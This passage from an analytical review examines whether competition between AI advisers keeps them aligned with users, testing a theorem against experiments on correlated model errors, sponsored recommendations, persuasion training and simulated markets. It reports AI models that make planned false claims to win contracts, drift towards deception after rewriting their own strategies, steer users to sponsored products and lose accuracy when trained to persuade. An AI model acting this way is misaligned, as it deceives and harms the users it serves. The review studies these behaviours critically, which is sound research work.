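For Strong Market Alignment, the fitting error was 30% to 40% larger. The guarantee also depends on how much weight some provider puts on each user, because her possible loss is 2ε divided by that weight. Among political groups, this division increased the worst-off group's loss by a factor of about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Even with a factor of 7, ε would have to be below 0.07 to guarantee that group anything. Adding one or two models reduced the factor by orders of magnitude, but for religious groups it took four or five models to stabilize. Mormon and Jewish respondents' protection depended heavily on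 particular models, so they might lose much of it if one of those models left the market.

In all these survey tests, a model's opinions stand in for its provider's goals. A drug company's model could give balanced answers about gender and the economy even though the company gains from every sale of drug A.

### From an average fit to a guarantee

The tests measure an average error, while ε is the largest error over all actions and states. A mean squared error of 0.0025 could come from an error of 0.05 everywhere, in which case the user loses at most 0.1. It could also come from an error of 0.5 on one item in 100 and none on the rest, in which case Theorem 1 guarantees nothing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* acknowledges that a small average error is necessary for its conditions but not sufficient.

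Some large errors may not matter, such as those about the drug that no sensible doctor would prescribe. But the tests count every scenario, film or survey question equally, while an adviser with something to gain would steer the user towards the cases where the fit is bad.

The theorem requires only that suitable weights exist, so the researchers were free to choose the weights themselves. But they could find suitable weights only because they already had the user's utility and every adviser's. To check its own market, a hospital would need to know how much each provider gains from each decision its doctors might make.

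### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game where the user picks one adviser after a trial, using three tables of utilities. Two were artificial, with three states, three or four actions and five advisers. In the third, the states were six film genres with three films each, and the advisers had the tastes of six groups of MovieLens fans.

Each adviser starts with the rule it would choose if it were the only adviser, and the user picks the adviser whose rule serves her best. The rejected advisers then take turns looking for a rule that would win her over and leave them better off. The process, known as *best-response dynamics*, stops when no adviser can find such a rule.

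In one of the artificial tables, there are three equally likely states. In each state, the right action gives the user a payoff of 0.92, a safe action gives 0.78 and any other action gives 0.10. Adviser 1 gains most from the right action in state 1, and adviser 2 gains most from the right action in state 2. Each adviser prefers the safe action to the right one in the other two states.

| Recommended in states 1, 2 and 3 | User | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
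|---|---|---|---|
| Right, safe, safe (adviser 1's favourite) | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, right, safe (adviser 2's favourite) | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Right, right, safe | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Right, right, right | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The user begins with adviser 1. Adviser 2 can win her over by recommending the right action in states 1 and 2, which raises its own utility from 0.50 to 0.58. Adviser 1 could win her back only by recommending the right action in every state, which would reduce its utility to 0.38, so the process stops. Adviser 2 has raised the user's utility from 0.83 to 0.87. Adviser 2 had another option with the same utility for itself, which was to recommend the safe action in state 1 and the right action in the other states. Adviser 1 would then have responded by recommending the right action in every state, and the user's utility would have been 0.92.

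The calculation assumes that the user follows the recommendations. If she knew adviser 2's rule, she could do better, because she could infer state 3 from "safe" and take the right action for it.

Because the outcome of best-response dynamics can depend on the path taken, the researchers also searched for the equilibrium that is worst for the user. They only had to check cases where every adviser uses the same rule, since rejected advisers can copy the chosen one without changing the outcome. The 2ε bound held even in the worst equilibrium, though the user's loss sometimes reached it exactly. In about a quarter of the film markets, best-response dynamics led to a better result for the user than the worst equilibrium. The user's worst-case utility generally rose as advisers joined, often sharply with the second.

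The film table comes closest to real preferences, but it is an easy case. The drama fans rated every film between 0.02 and 0.07 higher than viewers in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their adviser's utility alone, minus a constant, is within 0.025 of the user's. The choice of film also matters little. If the genres are equally likely, choosing the worst of the three films every time lowers the user's utility by only about 0.08 on average.

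### Mistakes that models share

The case for independent errors weakens if different companies' models tend to err together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed, so as models become more accurate, they may lose some of the diversity that Proposition 3 needs.

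Models choosing the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict is weak evidence that their errors are linked, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest and would attract even models that erred independently. Shared mistakes still limit what a user gains by asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence, but on a sample of only 46 questions.

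Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of this correlation would exist without a shared bias, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. Averaging the three forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

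In Collina and colleagues' model, these factual mistakes affect the aligned benchmark, not ε. Suppose every medical model wrongly believes that drug A suits a certain tenth of patients. An adviser with exactly the doctor's aims would make the same mistake, so the doctor could reach her benchmark and still treat those patients wrongly. Shared factual errors raise ε only if they come with shared errors about what is worth wanting. They may well do so, since Spiro's possible explanations include overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning, which could also shape a model's preferences.

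### Similar answers and similar values

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. Different models' answers to the same request scored 71% to 82% on average on a measure of similarity in meaning, while randomly paired answers to unrelated requests scored 10% to 20%.

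Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Even answers with different ideas typically scored 70% to 72% for similarity. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this baseline, and in their test of 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. But Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the effect.

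*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with people, covering 23 models and 13 languages. Most pairs of models gave answers that were more alike than those from pairs of people. Switching models still added variety, since answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for repeated answers from one model.

Similar wording is weak evidence of similar goals, and *Utility Engineering* (2025) compares goals more directly. It assigns each model utilities for many possible outcomes and finds that these utilities become more alike as models grow, even across model families. It suggests shared training data as the cause. ε shrinks if the models converge towards what users want, but if they converge towards something else, the shared bias stays in ε however many models enter the market. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) questions whether a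 model has one stable set of preferences, because models ranked countries differently depending on the deployment context. Biases that cancel in one application might therefore not cancel in another.

Models from different companies also seem to have different priorities. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) put more than 300,000 requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Each request forced a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and protecting the user's business. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and the OpenAI and xAI models efficiency.

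The researchers wrote the requests to provoke disagreement and favoured divisive ones when removing near-duplicates, so these shares don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. Market alignment also requires models to differ in the right directions. Models that disagree about efficiency and emotional depth could still all prefer that the doctor prescribe a drug when the patient would do better without one.

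## How language models behave when they compete for users

Theorem 1 is about providers that work out which conversation rule benefits them most. Experiments can test whether language models act on such incentives and whether a rival makes them more truthful. In The Confidence Game, a model misreported its odds to collect fees, but it had no competitor. In other experiments, models had an incentive to please a sponsor or outdo a rival. Most of these experiments found more misleading advice, but their users knew much less about the advisers than the theorem assumes.

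### Models told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models handle a conflict between a user and the company that deploys them. In one test, models with a mild instruction to favour a sponsor could recommend either a cheap flight or the sponsor's, which cost nearly twice as much. According to Goodie, which publishes marketing guides, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 about 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. In another test, GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with a sponsored option 94% of the time, according to Feedbagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* (2026).

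The models followed an operator's instruction and gained nothing from the sale. Such an instruction is the simplest way for a provider to turn its commercial interest into a conversation rule. The spread from 28% to 83% suggests that a model's training affects how well the instruction works, but it doesn't show what deployed chatbots do. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviewed the official documentation of the main AI products in May 2026 and found clearly labelled advertisements, but no documented auction for placing sponsored content inside the answers.

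Users can sometimes undo the instruction to recommend sponsored products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests on 12 models and added four prompts that an ordinary user could type. The strongest prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average for ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. A provider that expected these prompts could write a firmer instruction, and the providers in Collina and colleagues' game would expect them.

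In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, models instructed to sell used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer. They added caveats and warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) points out that users can overlook sponsored recommendations even when the chatbot discloses them.

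### Training on what persuades

A provider can also end up with a slanted model without meaning to, by keeping whichever version sells best. El and Zou (2025) did something close to this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news stories.

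A model with instructions to stay truthful wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them without seeing the product description or article the texts were based on. The model then trained on the version most of these simulated readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' reasons.

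GPT-4o then compared the texts with the source material and flagged the misleading ones. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which readers preferred the trained model to its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Misleading content | Qwen: share flagged, before and after | Qwen: win rate | Llama: share flagged, before and after | Llama: win rate |
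|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 50.5% | 2.3% → 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 53.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 57.5% | 7.8% → 5.5% | 52.4% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, but from a low level. The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

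Misleading content also did not always bring an advantage. Under the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, or about 5 more pitches in 1,024, while its win rate was 50.1%. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average.

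The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou did not test whether people would notice the false claims if they could check them, and they suggest that real users might penalise fabrication.

In what El and Zou describe as competition, both versions of a pitch promoted the same product, so neither writer would have gained by telling the reader what was wrong with it. The judge who faces two prosecutors is in the same position as that reader, since neither prosecutor wants to reveal that a defendant is innocent.

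Training for persuasion can reduce accuracy even when a model has no rival. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting raised it by as much as 27%. A check of 466,769 of the models' claims found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

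The models in that study had no competitor, so the reward for persuading was enough to produce the effect. That kind of reward may also explain El and Zou's results, because they compare trained models with untrained ones but never compare models with and without a rival.

### Bidding against a rival

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called the Bidding Arena, in which two models compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each bidder receives the client's requirements and its own true costs and abilities, but not its rival's. GPT-4o acts as the client, reading the bidders' statements and picking a winner. It also acts as an auditor, comparing each statement with the bidder's true profile. The bidders are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2.

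In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other can do it in 10 days but needs $6,500. To be honest, each bidder would have to admit that it can't meet one of the requirements, but a bidder that lies never has to do the work. The client is also instructed to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements.

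When the models debated each other under instructions that did not mention deception, each made at least one false statement in 80% to 92% of its debates and about three per debate. When the instructions explicitly permitted deception, the range was 86% to 100%, and each model made about four false statements per debate. Ying and colleagues conclude that permission increases deception without increasing success, but the models' average win rate could not have risen, because both models in each debate had permission and one's win was the other's loss.

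A rival's questions did not stop this. The bidders could challenge each other's claims, but neither knew the other's true costs, so a challenger could only look for inconsistencies. B's drug adviser could do more, because it knew which drug each patient needed and could tell the doctor what A's adviser had left out.

In one part of the study, each model reviewed a session of five rounds and then rewrote its own instructions. Ying and colleagues report that all six models won more often and deceived more afterwards, even though the request to revise did not mention deception. When the original instructions also did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. For the other five models, this share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points.

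The size of these changes is doubtful because the "before" figures are inconsistent. They come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal, so the share of sessions containing a falsehood should equal the share of turns containing one, but for GPT-5 they are 94% and 64%. No bidder won more than 12% of the time, although the client had to choose one of the two. The debates provide a better baseline because their win rates have no such inconsistency. Between 34% and 64% of debate turns contained a falsehood, compared with 48% to 78% of turns after the rewriting, which still suggests a drift towards deception, but a smaller one.

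The models planned most of their false statements. Three of them wrote notes while revising their strategies. Gemini's notes included an explicit decision to deceive in 80% of turns, and Qwen's did in 60%.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether models could win honestly. In ten of the scenarios, they advised the three models either to deceive or to compete without lying. They then tried the resulting strategies on nine scenarios that the models had not seen. Qwen won every time with the deceptive strategy and 67% of the time with the supposedly honest one. They conclude from this and similar results that deception carries over to new situations better than honesty does.

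But the "honest" bidders still made false claims in about 40% of their turns. Gemini and Kimi made more than five per session, compared with fewer than four when they received no advice. The bidders' original instructions also permitted deception. The comparison therefore shows little about how a truthful bidder would have done.

### Platforms that exaggerate

The client in the Bidding Arena never finds out whether the winner kept its promises. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study users who do find out, one purchase at a time. A user's AI agent asks several platforms for a recommendation, and each offers an item worth r to the user, on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform reports the value as

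A = r + λ(1 − r),

where λ is the degree of exaggeration. An honest platform has a λ of 0, and a platform with a λ of 1 claims that every item is perfect. The user's agent tends to pick the item with the highest score, with some random variation, and the chosen platform earns the item's true value. The platforms are simple algorithms, and no language model writes the reports, so the study tests the logic of such a market and not the honesty of any model.

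If the agent takes reports at face value, every platform claiming a value of 1 is an equilibrium, because a platform that claimed less would only reduce its chance of being chosen. The reports then give the user no information about the items, and the user gets an average one.

Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agent keep a correction for each platform, which it subtracts from that platform's next report. After each purchase, the agent moves the correction a fifth of the way towards the exaggeration it has just discovered. Suppose a platform always claims 1 for items worth 0.6. The correction goes from 0 to 0.08, then to 0.144, and eventually approaches 0.4. The corrected score therefore approaches the true value of 0.6, although every report is still false. The judge who knew that reports were reversed could recover the truth in the same way.

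The researchers simulated 128 users over 4,096 rounds, in an invented market and in one built from Amazon product data. In some runs, the platforms used a learning algorithm to find the degree of exaggeration that benefited them most. The table shows how much better or worse off users were with 16 platforms than if each user had stayed with one.

| Platforms' behaviour | Invented market, no records | Invented market, records | Amazon data, no records | Amazon data, records |
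|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, varied exaggeration | −0.007 | 0.055 | −0.013 | −0.008 |
| Always claim 1 | −0.062 | 0.030 | −0.016 | −0.009 |
| Learn what pays | −0.039 | 0.048 | −0.014 | −0.008 |

Without records, access to more platforms left users worse off on average in every case. Records helped in both markets, but in the Amazon market they did not clearly make up for the loss. The main problem there was random variation in the agent's choices rather than exaggeration. The platforms' best items differed so little in value that this variation harmed users more than the wider selection helped them. Even in the invented market, about a third of users were worse off when the platforms learned which behavior was rewarded.

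Zheng and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from misreporting. Compared with accurate reports, the average loss is at most

nΨ/T + δ/(2ν),

where n is the number of platforms, T the number of purchases per user, δ the range over which a platform's overstatement varies, and ν the amount of randomness in the agent's choices. Ψ depends on ν and on how fast the agent updates its records, and is about 13.4 here. With 16 platforms and 4,096 purchases, the first term is only 0.05. The second is harder to control. With ν at 0.1, as in the simulations, a variation of just 0.02 in a platform's overstatement adds 0.1 to the possible loss. The guarantee is therefore useful against steady exaggeration, but not against a platform that builds up a good record and then exploits it.

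More competitors can leave the user worse off because she has to try each one to learn how much it exaggerates. Suppose her original platform offers items worth 0.5, a new one offers items worth 1, and 28 others offer worthless items, but all claim 1. Even if one purchase fully corrects a platform's record, her first 15 purchases are worth at most 0.1 on average. In a separate simulation where the added platforms were weak, the loss from misreporting rose from 0.005 with 4 platforms to 0.056 with 32.

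### Sellers who hide nothing

Sellers who state every fee correctly may still profit from a buyer's mistakes. Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, had an AI buyer, Qwen3-8B, choose between two subscriptions or buy neither. Each seller could add 0, 4 or 8 to its monthly price, and could describe its fees directly, in a confusing order, or in units the buyer had to convert. The wording never changed what the buyer would pay.

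Ning compared two ways of helping the buyer. With a calculator, the model wrote a formula for each total price, and a program calculated the totals and chose the better offer. With disclosure, the model received both correct totals and chose for itself. Across all combinations of prices and wordings in 48 scenarios, the best option was chosen on average 84% of the time with the calculator and 69% with disclosure.

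Ning then used the buyer's choices to calculate which prices and wordings the sellers would pick in equilibrium. In the equilibrium worst for the buyer, she gained 53.1 units of money with disclosure but only 32.9 with the calculator. The calculator made fewer mistakes, but sellers could profit from the ones it made. With one seller's price and wording held fixed, the other earned 28.2 by adding 4 to its price and listing its fees in a confusing order, but would have earned only 17.7 by describing the same fees directly. With disclosure, the seller earned more by cutting its extra charge to zero.

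One of the calculator's mistakes involved a choice between two subscriptions. The first was worth 288 to the buyer and cost 166.8, a gain of 121.2. The second was worth 348 and cost 288, a gain of 60. The model omitted some fees from both formulas and got totals of 129 and 162. The program calculated correctly from these totals and chose the second subscription, so the buyer lost about half of her possible gain.

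The reversal may not hold in other scenarios. When Ning fixed the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tested them on the other 16, disclosure was ahead by 25.5 (95% interval 10.7 to 42.1). When he resampled the scenarios and recalculated the equilibrium each time, the difference ranged from −13.3 to 33.8. The sellers' responses were also calculated, so the study doesn't show that real sellers would find these strategies.

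Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation of a market with AI agents on both sides. Consumers' assistants search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and buy. Its designers built it to measure how much consumers gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. Researchers could use such a simulation to vary the number of competing sellers while keeping the models the same, which neither the Bidding Arena nor El and Zou's experiment did.

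### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

The four experiments with competing parties each break at least two of the assumptions behind Theorem 1.

| Experiment | What a competitor gains from | What the audience knows | Could a rival correct a misleading claim? | Do the biases cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding for contracts | Being chosen | Only what the bidders say | Only by spotting inconsistencies | No |
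| Writing pitches | Having its version preferred | Only the two texts | It has no reason to, as both promote the same thing | No |
| Recommending items | The value of its item, if chosen | The reports, and the true value of past purchases | No, each platform knows only its own items | Yes |
| Selling subscriptions | Its profit, if chosen | Every fee, but the buyer may misread them | There is no false claim to correct | No |

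The Bidding Arena would fall outside the theorem even if the client weren't credulous. Exactly one bidder wins regardless of which would serve the client better, so no weighted sum of the bidders' payoffs can track the client's interests. Ravindran and Cui's theorem about opposed interests doesn't apply either, because a bidder can reveal only its own abilities, not the whole state.

The recommendation market comes closest to the theorem's setting. A platform earns the value of its item if the user picks it and nothing otherwise, so the platforms' payoffs always add up to the user's utility. Market alignment therefore holds exactly, yet when the agent keeps no records, it is an equilibrium for every platform to exaggerate. This equilibrium depends on the agent not knowing the platforms' rules, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

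Suppose two platforms each offer an item whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each earns its item's value if the user chooses it. If both always claim 1, the user picks at random and gets 0.5 on average, while each platform gets 0.25. If one platform became honest and the user knew it, she would choose its item whenever it was worth more than 0.5. That platform's average would rise to 0.375 and hers to 0.625, so it would no longer be an equilibrium for both platforms to always claim 1. But an agent that takes reports at face value would choose the rival's claimed 1 over an honest 0.8, so the honest platform would not get this gain.

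Even a user who knew the rules might not get the better item. Neither platform knows the value of the other's item, so they have no shared information that could give her a benchmark above 0.5.

The imperfect user in Theorem 2 makes errors that depend only on how much each option is worth to her, so a seller can't change them by rewording its offer. Ning's AI buyer, however, made errors that depended on the wording, which gave sellers a reason to choose confusing descriptions. Ning proves that this reason disappears if the buyer calculates every price correctly and complicated wording has even a small cost.

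None of these results therefore contradicts Theorem 1, and several agree with what the theory predicts for other kinds of user. Two bidders whose client believes their promises do best by promising everything, like the drug advisers with a credulous doctor. The results do contradict the looser idea that competition is enough to keep an AI adviser truthful.

One finding is harder to reconcile with the theory's assumption that providers choose whichever rule earns them the most. El and Zou's Qwen model learned to misrepresent products more often, but its pitches sold hardly any better. A provider that trains its models this way may end up with a less honest adviser even when honesty would not have reduced its profits.
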